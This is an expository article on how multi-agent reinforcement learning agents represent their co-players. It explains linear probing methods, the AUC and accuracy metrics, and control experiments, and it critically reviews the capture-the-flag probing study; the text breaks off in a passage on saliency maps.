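# Representations of Other Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems

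## How agents learn among other agents, and how researchers look inside them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. The agents may be teammates, opponents or something in between, such as robots in a warehouse, players in a video game or traders in a market. An agent's reward depends on what the others do, so information about them is often useful. The usual training methods reward agents only for results, not for representing what a teammate can see or where an opponent is heading. Researchers have nonetheless looked for this information in the internal activity of trained agents' neural networks, and have often found it.

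### A small game

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) explains most of the field with one toy example, level-based foraging. Robots move around a grid scattered with apples. Each robot and each apple has a level, and robots next to an apple can pick it up if their levels add up to at least the apple's level.

When there is only one robot, the agent controlling it receives an *observation* at each time step (here, the positions of the robot and the remaining apples) and picks one of six *actions*: move up, down, left or right, collect, or do nothing. The game then updates and returns a *reward*, a number such as 1 when the robot picks up an apple and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is a full run of the game, which ends when the apples or the time run out.

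The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed into probabilities over actions. In modern work this rule is a neural network, and at the start it picks more or less at random. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected *return*, which is the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an apple that arrives two steps from now adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$ to the current return. A *value function* is the return the agent can expect from a situation if it keeps following its current policy, so it is high when the robot stands beside an apple it can lift and low when the nearest one is across the grid.

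Many algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate this value function. The training algorithm makes an action more likely in similar situations if it turns out better than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it turns out worse. The critic is not needed after training, because the policy alone selects actions.

### A second learner

If we add a second robot with its own agent, make both robots level 1, and put down a level 2 apple, neither robot can lift the apple alone. Whether a robot should walk towards it then depends on where the other robot is going.

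An agent can learn alongside other agents without any change to its learning algorithm. It can treat its co-player (any other agent in the game, whether teammate, partner or opponent) as part of the environment. Albrecht and colleagues report that this approach, *independent learning*, often performs well in practice. However, the co-player is also learning, so a move that worked early in training may stop working later, even though the rules of the game haven't changed.

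Some algorithms address this by giving each agent an explicit model of its co-players. The designers train an extra network to predict the co-players' actions, and its output feeds into the policy. In a foraging experiment in the textbook, agents with such a model collected apples sooner and ended with higher average returns. Because the designers built the model into these agents, finding it there is not a discovery, and agents without such a component are more interesting to examine.

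### Facts that are out of view

So far each robot could see the whole grid. In the partially observable version of the game, it sees only the squares around it. Suppose a robot passed an apple a few steps ago and the apple is now out of view. Going back may be the best move, but the robot can't tell this from its current observation. Its policy has to depend on the history of observations, $\pi(a_t \mid o_0, \dots, o_t)$. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) notes that policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history, although they do fine in some simple games.

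The ideal summary of the history is the *belief state*, which gives a probability for every situation the game might be in and is updated by Bayes' rule after each observation. Computing it exactly is infeasible in most games, because the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables and the calculation requires the rules of the game, which the agent does not have. With co-players, as Albrecht and colleagues point out, the agent would also need probabilities for what the others have observed and done, and for that it would need to know their policies.

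What designers use instead is a recurrent network. At each step it combines the newest observation with its *hidden state*, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers left over from the previous step, and produces a new hidden state:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The hidden state is the network's memory. The policy can act on an apple that has dropped out of view, or an opponent who has stepped behind a wall, only if the hidden state retains information about it. No one specifies in advance what the numbers in the hidden state represent, because the network learns during training to retain whatever information helps increase the return.

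In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts and Bolland (2022) compared the hidden states of recurrent networks with the correct belief state as the networks learned to estimate the value of actions. During training, the hidden states came to share more information with beliefs about variables that matter for acting well, and less with beliefs about irrelevant ones. If this carries over to co-players, a hidden state should hold facts about them that bear on reward, and probably not much else about them.

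### Who the co-players are

Which facts about a co-player bear on reward depends a good deal on who sits across the table during training.

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines *self-play* as agents interacting with copies or past versions of themselves. An agent that meets only its current copy gains little from inferring its co-player's habits, because they are always the same and training can build the right response into the weights. The co-player's location, past observations and next action still vary. Playing against past versions also restores some variety in habits.

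*Population training* draws an agent's co-players from a set of different agents. For example, in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together at capture the flag, sampling teammates and opponents from among them. Teammates may differ in how well they shoot and in whether they tend to attack or stay near their own base. An agent that can recognize these traits in the first minute of a five-minute game can adjust its play for the rest of the game.

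Researchers can also hold the co-players fixed, using either hand-written scripts or trained networks that no longer learn. With one fixed co-player, the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem because the co-player's policy never changes. The agent may still need to keep track of where the co-player has gone. If researchers instead draw a different fixed co-player for each episode, the agent can again benefit from telling them apart.

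### What the critic sees, and who shares the weights

The critic is used only during training, so designers can give it information that the policy will never have. It estimates $V(s)$ from the full state $s$ of the game, while each policy uses only its own observations. This arrangement is *centralised training with decentralised execution*, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes it as the dominant approach to cooperative games.

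*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that play hide-and-seek, a competitive game. The agents' policy network receives no data on objects or players that are behind an obstacle or outside a 135-degree cone in front of the agent. The critic, a separate network, receives data on all objects and players.

Researchers looking for representations of other agents need to examine the critic and the policy separately. A critic that receives an opponent's position as input trivially contains that information, but after the opponent goes out of sight, the policy's hidden state contains its position only if the network has retained or inferred it. The critic's privileged information does reach the policy indirectly, because the critic's estimates guide updates to the policy's weights during training. But the policy can learn only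 general patterns this way, such as where opponents tend to hide. Information about where a particular opponent is in a given episode must come from the agent's own observations.

Designers also often have all agents use one set of weights, which is called *parameter sharing*. Each agent still has its own observations and hidden state, so two robots with the same network can act differently at the same moment. Sharing makes training more efficient because every agent's experience trains the same network. Baker and colleagues shared weights in their reported experiments and found that agents with separate weights went through the same stages of strategy but needed more training data.

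When agents share weights, the network that picks one agent's moves is also its co-player's policy. Given the co-player's observations and hidden state, it would output the co-player's action probabilities, but the agent lacks those inputs.

### Reading a hidden state with a probe

The standard tool for finding out what a hidden state contains is the linear probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity without affecting its training. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the name. In the foraging game, for example, a probe could test whether a robot's hidden state indicates if a partner it cannot currently see is standing next to an apple.

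1. *Record.* The researcher freezes the agent's weights, lets it play many episodes, and saves its hidden state at every step where the partner is out of view.
2. *Label.* The game engine holds the true position of everything, so a script can mark each saved hidden state "yes" or "no". The agent never receives these labels.
3. *Fit.* The researcher fits a logistic regression, $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds one weight per number in it, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. For a hidden state of 256 numbers that makes 257 parameters. Only these change.
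4. *Test.* The researcher scores the probe on episodes that played no part in the fitting. Holding back whole episodes matters, because neighbouring steps of one episode have nearly identical hidden states, and a random split of steps would leave near-copies of the test data in the fitting data.

A recent single-agent example of probing is *CORA* (2026), which tests agents on a task where they must remember a target object. The probe is one linear layer that predicts the object from the agent's final hidden state, fitted on 80% of the samples and tested on the other 20%. It was right 98.8% of the time on average for agents with the paper's proposed memory design, and 80.2% for agents built on Mamba, an existing recurrent architecture.

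Researchers use simple linear probes because a more powerful probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network's representations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method in language research, describes a check in which researchers replace the labels with random ones, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising. Linear probes tended to do much better on the real labels than on the random ones. The gap tended to be small for non-linear probes, which suggests that some of their high scores came from memorisation.

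A second check is to run the same probe on the same network with random weights. Belinkov reports that probes can decode a significant amount of information from such a network even though it has learned nothing, because its activity still depends on its inputs. A probe's score on a trained agent therefore means little without the score on the untrained one. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) took a similar precaution with an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Its linear probes predicted the agent's later moves from the agent's recurrent memory, and it used a comparison to gauge how much of that the probes could have learned to do by themselves.

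### Accuracy and AUC

Researchers mostly report probe results as either accuracy or AUC, which can differ widely for the same probe. *Accuracy* is the share of test cases the probe gets right. *AUC* is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of "yes" cases the probe catches against the share of "no" cases it wrongly flags, as the threshold for answering "yes" drops. This area equals the chance that the probe scores a randomly picked "yes" case higher than a randomly picked "no" case, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

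Suppose the partner stands next to an apple in 20 of 1,000 test moments. A useless probe that gives every moment the same low score always answers "no" and is right 980 times, so its accuracy is 98%, but its AUC is 0.5.

A second probe predicts "yes" 120 times, identifying all 20 true cases but raising 100 false alarms, so its accuracy is only 90%. If 50 of the false alarms score higher than every true case and the other 50 score lower, each true case outranks 930 of the 980 moments where the correct answer is "no", for an AUC of about 0.95. The second probe has clearly found something in the hidden state, yet accuracy alone would rank it below the first probe, which found nothing. A high AUC can also mislead, since five out of six of this probe's "yes" predictions are wrong. Many game events of interest are similarly rare, so an accuracy figure should be reported with the event's frequency.

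Researchers can use these tools to study whether a trained agent models the other agents it plays with, in a stronger sense than that a regression can recover a fact about them from its hidden state. They can also ask whether the agent had to model them. According to some theorems, an agent cannot be skilled in a single environment without a model of that environment. This might seem to imply that an agent cannot be skilled among other agents without a model of them.

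## What counts as representing another agent

Suppose a probe on a foraging robot's hidden state predicts, well above chance, which apple its partner will reach next. The robot may have inferred the partner's goal, or it may only have retained the direction the partner last moved. The direction would be enough for a decent score, because robots that move left tend to reach apples on the left. Whether this robot represents its partner depends on which fact about the partner is at issue and on how much we take "represents" to imply.

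### Five kinds of content

An *object tracker* is a useful comparison for every case. This program estimates the position and velocity of everything that moves, keeps each estimate for a while after the object goes out of view, and extrapolates the object's path in a straight line. It handles a robot and a rolling ball the same way.

The *physical state* of a co-player is what the game engine currently stores about its body, such as its position, heading, speed and any apple it carries. An object tracker holds nearly all of this information.

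A *game situation* is a fact about the current state of play that matters because of the rules, such as who holds a flag, or whether the robots beside an apple have high enough levels to lift it. It usually involves several objects at once. An object tracker can record that a flag is moving along with a player, but it lacks the rule that makes this important. A game situation can involve other players without involving anything they see or want.

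What a co-player *can see* depends on its current observation, $o^j_t$, where $j$ labels the co-player. What it *believes* depends on its whole history of observations, $o^j_0, \dots, o^j_t$. An object tracker with a map of the walls is only some geometry away from working out another player's line of sight. Beliefs are harder because they can be false. If an apple vanishes while the partner is looking elsewhere, the tracker registers that the apple is gone, but the partner's policy still runs on observations in which it is there. To expect the partner to walk to the empty square, an agent has to keep the partner's information separate from its own. (For a trained network, "belief" here means only what its observations so far support.)

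A *trait* is a property that stays constant through an episode and shapes how the co-player acts, such as its skill at a task or its tendency to guard its own base. Speed is a borderline case because an object tracker has a player's velocity at each moment but does not combine those readings into an expectation about how fast the player will be at its next job. Traits must also vary across co-players for there to be anything to represent. This rules out agents that only ever play with their current copy.

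An *intention* is the goal a co-player is pursuing or the action it is about to take. Extrapolating from a co-player's current movement predicts many of its next actions correctly, because a player walking left usually keeps walking left. A probe for intentions therefore has to predict better than extrapolation, and the best moments to test it are just before a player turns.

Goals are also hard to label. A scripted partner has a variable that holds its target, but a trained network does not, so researchers infer its goal from what happens later. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2026) labelled each moment of a foraging game with the food the opponent reached next, or with the opponent's final position if it reached none. If an opponent changed course halfway, its later target became the label for the whole stretch.

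### Present, used, predictive

The claim that an agent represents a given kind of fact about its co-player can be weak or strong. The weakest version is that the information is *present* in the hidden state. A stronger version is that the policy *uses* it, so that changing this information in the hidden state, and nothing else, would change what the agent does. The strongest is that the hidden state works as a *predictive* model of the co-player that stays accurate in circumstances training did not cover, such as a new map or an unfamiliar partner.

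Information can be present without the policy using it. Petran and Edelkamp gave their learning agent a heatmap, produced by a separate network, of where its opponent was probably going. When they trained both networks together from scratch, the early heatmaps were noise, so the agent's weights on that input fell to almost zero and rarely recovered. Good forecasts that came later therefore had little effect on the agent's behaviour. They solved this by first training the forecasting network on games between scripted players. Something similar can happen inside a network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used interventions to show that only a few locations in a language network held the relevant information in a form that affected the output. Probes discriminated much less between locations.

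A policy can also use information about a co-player without having a predictive model. For example, a robot that always moves in the opposite direction to its partner's last step will avoid some wasted trips to the apple its partner is heading for. But on a map where walls force the partner to start by moving away from its apple, the same rule will send both robots to that apple.

Philosophers add a further condition, *misrepresentation*. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, lists it with information and use among the criteria for representing a property. It must be possible for the internal state to be wrong about the property, and its errors should help explain the system's failures. If a robot's hidden state indicates that its partner is going left when the partner is going right, the robot should act as if the partner were going left.

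The term "world model" often means something weaker than a predictive model. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require only that a simple function can read a simplified state of the world from the network's activity, and leave aside whether the network can predict what happens next. They also do not infer a world model from performance, because a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe without containing anything worth calling a world model. For the same reason, an agent's good predictions of a familiar partner on a familiar map are weak evidence that it has a model of that partner.

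### Measuring what is present

The claim that information is present has an exact form:

$$I(h; z \mid o) = H(z \mid o) - H(z \mid h, o) > 0$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $z$ is the fact about the co-player and $o$ is the agent's current observation. $H(z \mid o)$ is the uncertainty about $z$ that remains once $o$ is known, measured in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). The inequality means that also knowing $h$ reduces this uncertainty. Conditioning on $o$ is necessary because a hidden state partly reflects the latest observation. Without it, every agent that can see its partner would count as having something in memory about the partner's position.

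Researchers can't compute this quantity exactly for a hidden state of several hundred numbers, but they can estimate a closely related one. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) introduced a method for this, *conditional probing*, for language models. One probe receives the baseline (here $o$) together with $h$, a second receives the baseline with zeros in place of $h$, and the researcher subtracts the second score from the first. The more obvious procedure, scoring one probe on $h$ alone and another on $o$ alone, can mislead because if $h$ holds only the part of the answer that $o$ lacks, it may score lower than $o$ and seem to add nothing.

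Unlike the formula, the estimate measures only the information that a particular family of probes, such as linear ones, can extract. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of an encrypted document, which carries as much information about its topic as the plain text but is useless to a reader without the key. This distinction also matters for hidden states because, as *Before the Choice* (2026) points out for deterministic models, internal activity contains nothing that was absent from the complete input. A hidden state can preserve facts that are no longer in the current observation, or make them easier to read, but it can't hold more information about a partner than the agent's history of observations does.

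### A partner at a fork

A small example shows how much a probe's score depends on the setting. A partner starts at a fork between two corridors, having picked the left or the right goal with equal probability. At each step it moves toward its goal with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. After two steps to the left, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{two left steps}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8^2}{0.5 \times 0.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2} = \frac{0.64}{0.68} \approx 0.94$$

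Each left step multiplies the odds of the left goal by four and each right step divides them by four. One step each way therefore brings the probability back to 0.5.

Now take three agents that watch this partner. One tracks the posterior probability, and another remembers only the last step. Both of these see nothing but an arrow for the partner's latest move. The third agent has no memory but sees which square the partner occupies. A probe that tries to read the partner's goal after two steps would give these results:

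| Agent | Accuracy, hidden state | AUC, hidden state | AUC, observation alone | $I(h;z \mid o)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the posterior | 80% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.18 bits |
| Remembers the last step | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Sees the position | 80% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

All three have the same accuracy. The posterior separates strong evidence from no evidence, but after one step in each direction, a guess is right half the time whatever the agent remembers. AUC is higher for the posterior because of this distinction. After a third step, accuracy would also be higher for the posterior, at 90% compared with 80% for the last step.

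The agent that sees its partner's position matches the posterior tracker on both scores. The posterior depends only on how many more left steps than right steps the partner has taken, and the partner's square reveals that number. The probe on the observation alone does equally well without the agent's network, which shows that the observation already contains this information.

When the partner then walks behind a wall, every agent's current observation is blank. The tracker's hidden state still carries 0.46 bits about the goal. An agent that remembers the last step it saw carries 0.28 bits, and one that remembers the last position carries the full 0.46. All three satisfy $I(h;z \mid o) > 0$, although the last two do no more than an object tracker would. A researcher who wants to claim more than object tracking can add the partner's last visible position and velocity to the baseline alongside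 $o$.

In this game, though, that stricter baseline would bring the posterior tracker down to zero too, since position and posterior carry the same information about the goal. The tracker also does not meet Li and colleagues' condition for calling a world model *learned*, that no function as simple as the probe could read the model directly from the input. If the input is the full list of steps, their sum is the log odds of the left goal, up to a constant factor.

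Changing the game can help show whether the hidden state holds the partner's goal or its displacement. Suppose the corridors now cross, so that the left-hand path leads to the right-hand goal, and the agents can see this. A researcher fits a probe for the goal in the old layout and applies it in the new one. The probe will keep working if the hidden state holds the goal, but will predict the wrong goal most of the time if it holds the displacement. This is also a small test of the predictive claim.

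The agent in this example can also misrepresent its partner. In one of every 17 episodes that begin with two left steps, the partner is heading right, and an agent that relies on the posterior will prepare for the wrong goal.

### What the controls rule out

Four controls deal with different ways in which a probe can score well without the agent having learned anything about its co-players.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
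|---|---|---|
| Probe on the observation alone | The fact is visible at that moment | Simple memory of what was visible earlier |
| Same network with random weights | The architecture retains the fact without training | Training taught the network to remember, but not to infer |
| Shuffled labels | The probe memorises its data or exploits how often "yes" occurs | A different fact that goes along with the label |
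| Held-out co-players | The probe recognises individuals it was fitted on | Whether the policy uses the information |

A recurrent network with a single unit is enough to show how random weights can pass the test $I(h;z \mid o) > 0$. Let the observation be $1$ for a left step and $-1$ for a right step, start from $h_0 = 0$, and pick the weights arbitrarily:

$$h_t = \tanh(0.5\,h_{t-1} + o_t)$$

After two left steps the hidden state is 0.88. After a right step and then a left step it is 0.55. The latest observation is "left" in both cases, but the hidden states differ, and so do the chances that the partner is heading left (0.94 and 0.5). This network is untrained, yet its hidden state carries the same 0.18 bits as the posterior tracker's, and a linear probe on it reaches the same AUC of 0.90. Only the probe has learned to relate the hidden state to the partner's direction. Engineers use this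 effect in *reservoir computing*, which *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020) describes. A signal passes through a random recurrent network, and training adjusts only the layer that reads the result.

However, a recurrent network with random weights gradually loses information. *Scalable Online Recurrent Learning Using Columnar Neural Networks* (2021) examined two common recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU, and found that the gate controlling how much they retain starts at about 0.5. At that rate, about a thousandth of a signal is left after ten steps. How much is retained depends on the design and on the fact being remembered. *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026) tested several untrained designs after delays of up to 500 steps. Its own design retained information well in most tasks, but in two tasks the probe failed on every design.

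The untrained baseline is therefore hard to beat on facts about the last few steps and easy to beat on a trait that a partner revealed a minute ago. A trained network that beats it on an old fact has learned to retain information, but it may be retaining only raw observations.

Shuffling the labels tests the probe instead of the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) ran this check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by giving each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%.

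The same design would work for co-players. A researcher could assign each partner an invented trait by coin toss and test the probe on new episodes with the same partners. If the probe predicts the invented trait, the hidden state distinguishes individual partners and the probe has memorised which partner has which label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random-label tasks have little in common with the real task, because the best possible model for them only memorises. They are therefore reasonable for checking memorisation but not useful for much else.

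A full shuffle also destroys regularities unrelated to the agent's representation of its partner. Late in a game, for instance, a partner is more likely to be carrying something, so a probe could score well by decoding the time from the hidden state. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles a similar problem in language models by shuffling labels only among hidden states at the same position in the text. In a game, one could shuffle labels only among moments at the same time step, or only among moments when the partner is in the same part of the map. A probe trained on the unshuffled labels that beats this control must be using information besides the time or place that was held fixed.

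Holding out co-players means fitting the probe on some partners and testing it on others. This matters most for traits, because each partner has one value throughout, so a probe can learn the value by learning to recognize the partner. Holding out episodes doesn't prevent this if the same partners appear in both the fitting and the test data. They did in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, where Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) probed cooking agents for their partners' speeds and held out a fifth of the episodes with each partner.

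Another confound is specific to games. If an agent gets more reward by taking the corridor that its partner leaves free, its own plan to go right is evidence that the partner is going left, so a probe for the partner's intention may be decoding the agent's plan instead. Adding the agent's action probabilities to the baseline rules out this explanation. However, this strict control can also discount a real representation of the partner, because the action probabilities of a policy that uses such a representation well will often reflect it.

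### Partner models that designers build in

Some agents and networks represent others because their designers built them to do so. *Self Other-Modeling*, from Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), is a clear example. The agent's policy network takes as input the state of the game, the agent's own goal, and an estimate of the other player's goal. To obtain the estimate, the agent runs its own network from the other player's position. At each step it adjusts the estimate by gradient descent, typically ten times, so that the network assigns a higher probability to the action the other player took.

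In one game used to test Self Other-Modeling, two agents collect coins of three colours, and each agent has a goal colour that the other is not told. The shared reward grows with the square of the number of coins collected in each agent's colour and shrinks with the square of the number in the third colour, so both gain if each works out the other's colour early. Agents using Self Other-Modeling earned more reward than agents using any of three alternatives, including the same policy network without the input for the other agent's goal.

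This shows that an estimate of the partner's goal is useful, but not that one arises unprompted. The plainer network is more informative on that point. It was recurrent and had the same incentive, so its hidden state may have learned to encode an estimate of the partner's colour, but comparing rewards doesn't show whether it did.

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that observes single players in small grid worlds. One network summarises a player's past episodes, a second summarises the current episode, and a third combines the summaries to predict the player's next action, the object it will pick up and the squares it will visit. The first summary corresponds roughly to the player's traits, and the second to its beliefs or intentions.

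The observer's predictions took into account what a player had seen, as well as where the objects were. In one test, a player saw its preferred object but had to visit another square before going back for it. When the player reached that square, the objects sometimes swapped places. The observer saw every swap, but when the player could not see one, the observer correctly predicted that the player would still head for the old location. It did this even for players it had not encountered before. An observer trained on episodes without swaps showed the same pattern, although it did not learn a sharp limit to what players could see.

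By the standards above, this is a predictive model of other agents, but predicting them was the observer's entire task. Li and colleagues reserve the word *emergent* for models that a simple function can't recover from the network's output, to exclude cases where the task makes such a model almost inevitable. The observer also never plays, so it has no policy of its own that could use what it infers. Rabinowitz and colleagues named building such a system into a player as a next step.

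A network can also develop separate representations of several agents without a dedicated component for each. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict the joint behaviour of simple simulated agents that react to one another. Linear probes recovered the correct Bayesian belief about each of two agents almost perfectly, and the two beliefs occupied separate parts of the network's activity. Replacing one belief with one from a different history changed the predictions almost exactly as Bayes' rule would, so the network was using these beliefs to make its predictions.

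The network learned that separation without being designed to, but it was trained to predict the agents' behaviour. An agent trained only on reward has no such objective. Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any joint process of two signals could have come from two agents reacting to each other. Separate representations of two sources therefore don't show that a network represents either one as an agent with its own goals and view of the world.

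## The game situation and single neurons in capture-the-flag agents

Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to win at capture the flag, a team game, using images and rewards, and then probed the agents' hidden states. Unlike Rabinowitz and colleagues' observer, these agents were not trained to predict other players. The study came out as a preprint in 2018 and in *Science* in 2019.

### The game and its players

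The game is a modified version of Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter. Two teams of two play for five minutes, usually on a map newly generated for the match. To score, a player must pick up the flag at the opponents' base by touching it, then carry it to its own team's flag, which must be in place at the home base. Players can also tag opponents. A tagged player drops any flag it was carrying and reappears at its own base after a delay. The dropped flag is "stray" until someone touches it. It returns to its base immediately if a player from the team that owns it touches it, while an opponent who touches it picks it up again.

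Under these rules, the right move often depends on who holds which flag. An agent that brings the opponents' flag home while its own is missing can't score until it or its teammate recovers the missing flag.

Each agent receives an 84-by-84-pixel image from its own viewpoint 15 times a second. The image also shows the agent's team, its shield and the status of the flags. The agent then picks one of 540 combinations of moving, turning, jumping and tagging. It receives no map, can't see what the other players see, and can communicate with its teammate only through how it plays.

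The network has a fast recurrent part, which updates its hidden state at every step, and a slow one, which updates only once every several steps. The slow part forecasts a set of internal variables, and a penalty during training keeps the fast part's version close to this forecast unless new observations justify a change. The policy and the value function take only these variables as input. The network can also write to an external memory and read from it later.

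Agents that received a reward only for winning learned nothing, because that reward came too rarely. The researchers therefore rewarded each agent for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or having a teammate capture the flag. Each agent had its own weight for each event. Thirty agents trained together for about 450,000 games. For each game, the program picked one agent at random, chose three others, favoring those of similar skill, and split the four into teams at random. Weaker agents periodically copied the networks and event weights of stronger ones, with occasional random changes to the event weights.

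In a tournament with 40 human players, a pair of trained agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Quick reflexes and good aim account for some of this. The agents hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for humans, and fired at a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans. The *Science* version kept the length of training the same and added agents that saw the game with a delay of 267 milliseconds. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's own account of the work, reports that strong human players won only 21% of their games against these slower agents, and intermediate players won 12%. The agents' skill in a game with other agents therefore did not come only from speed.

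### What 200 probes could read

Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the state of the game, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?" They took the correct answer to each question at five points, from 20 frames before the recorded hidden state to 20 frames after it. They then trained a separate linear probe for each of the resulting 200 features on the hidden states of both recurrent parts.

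The researchers fitted the probes on 4.5 million moments of play, the equivalent of 1,000 full games. They used balanced logistic regression, which gives the "yes" and "no" moments equal total weight, however rare the "yes" moments are. To test the probes, they split the games into three groups, fitted on two and scored on the third, and repeated this until each group had served as the test.

"Recently" and "soon" cover a short range of times here, since 20 frames last about 1.3 seconds at 15 observations a second. The probes can show that an agent retains what happened a moment ago, but not that it remembers something a teammate did a minute earlier.

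The agents' hidden states encoded many of the features, and encoded recent events particularly well. The researchers single out the score for "both flags are stray", which happens only after players on both teams have dropped a flag. The probe reached an AUC of 91% for this feature on the full agent and 70% on a baseline trained by self-play.

The varied co-players are only one possible cause of this 21-point gap. The baseline played with copies of itself, but it also had a single recurrent part and received the game's standard points instead of rewards that evolved during training. The researchers trained intermediate agents, including one with population training and standard points, but they used these to compare playing strength and did not report probe scores for them.

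The researchers also repeated the probes on copies of the agent saved during training, which showed the order in which knowledge appeared. Facts about the agent's own base came first, then facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. Knowledge about tagging and the teammate's situation came later than the immediately useful knowledge about the flag.

This order fits Lambrechts and Bolland's finding that hidden states come to hold what matters for acting well. An agent that can't yet bring a flag home gains little from knowing what its teammate is doing. The agents' rewards changed in a similar direction. Early in training, picking up the opponents' flag had a large weight. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent's capture doubled. But facts about a teammate may also be harder to extract from images. On the indoor maps, a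 base is a room painted in its team's colour, while a teammate is a small figure who is often elsewhere on the map.

Jaderberg and colleagues also ran the probes on an untrained copy of the agent and plotted its scores next to those of the trained agents, but their text discusses only the comparison with the self-play agent. The untrained baseline matters here because it is hardest to beat on features close in time to the recorded hidden state, and every feature lies within 1.3 seconds of that state. They did not run a probe on the current image alone.

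### One unit for "my teammate has the flag"

The study's best-known result concerns single units. To find the unit most closely tied to a given fact, the researchers recorded 100 games against Bot 3, a scripted opponent of medium skill, and fitted a decision tree with one split. Such a tree selects one unit and one threshold, then gives one answer when the unit's activity is above the threshold and another when it is below. The researchers called the unit distinctly selective if the tree's answers were right in more than 97% of the 450,000 recorded steps.

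The researchers described one unit as active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. They compared it to *concept cells*, neurons in the human brain that respond to a particular person or object however it is presented. Another unit indicated whether an opponent had taken the agent's own flag. The full agent had four highly selective units, compared with two in the self-play baseline.

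After about 45,000 games of training, the agent already had this knowledge about its teammate, spread over many units. By around 200,000 games, researchers could read it from a single unit. This change doesn't mean the agent knew more about its teammate, because a linear probe can read a distributed representation just as well. But it does make the information easier for researchers to find and manipulate.

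How hard it is to reach 97% accuracy depends on how often the situation occurs. Over 450,000 steps, this standard allows 13,500 errors. If a situation holds in only 2% of steps, a tree with one split can predict "no" on both sides of its threshold and be wrong only 9,000 times, so every unit in the network would pass. The table shows how quickly the standard weakens as situations get rarer.

| Share of steps in which the situation holds | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Fewest "yes" moments a unit can catch at 97% accuracy |
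|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 85% |
| 10% | 90% | 70% |
| 4% | 96% | 25% |
| 2% | 98% | 0% |

Jaderberg and colleagues don't report how often the teammate held the flag, but we can estimate it roughly. Since a pair of agents captured 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans, it must have captured at least 16, or about eight per agent. If bringing a flag home takes five to ten seconds, a teammate holds the flag for 40 to 80 seconds of a five-minute game, or 13% to 27% of the time. The agents also beat Bot 3 in nearly every game, so the share in the recorded games was probably similar. That puts the teammate unit near the top of the table, where 97% is a demanding standard. The researchers also plotted the selective units' activity separately for moments when the situation did and didn't hold, and such a plot doesn't depend on how common the situation is.

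The comparison of four units with two is weaker evidence. A unit with 97.1% accuracy counts and one with 96.9% doesn't, so a tiny change in accuracy could change the total. The two agents also play differently, and high accuracy on whether a teammate has a flag is easier to reach for an agent whose teammate seldom has one. Reporting the AUC of each agent's best unit would have avoided both problems, and the researchers already used AUC for their probes.

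### Where the information comes from

The teammate unit represents the game situation, which involves another player. It is less clear whether the agent identifies that situation by keeping track of the other player, because the game allows two easier ways to do it.

One source of information about the teammate is the flag status on the screen. Only the two members of a team can carry the opponents' flag, so if the display shows that someone is carrying it and the agent isn't, the carrier must be the teammate. The agent can work this out without having seen its teammate since the start of the game.

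The researchers' *saliency maps* give some idea of what the units respond to. For each pixel, such a map shows how much a tiny change in the pixel would change some output of the network, here the activity of one unit:

$$\left\| \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x_{t,ij}} \right\|_1$$

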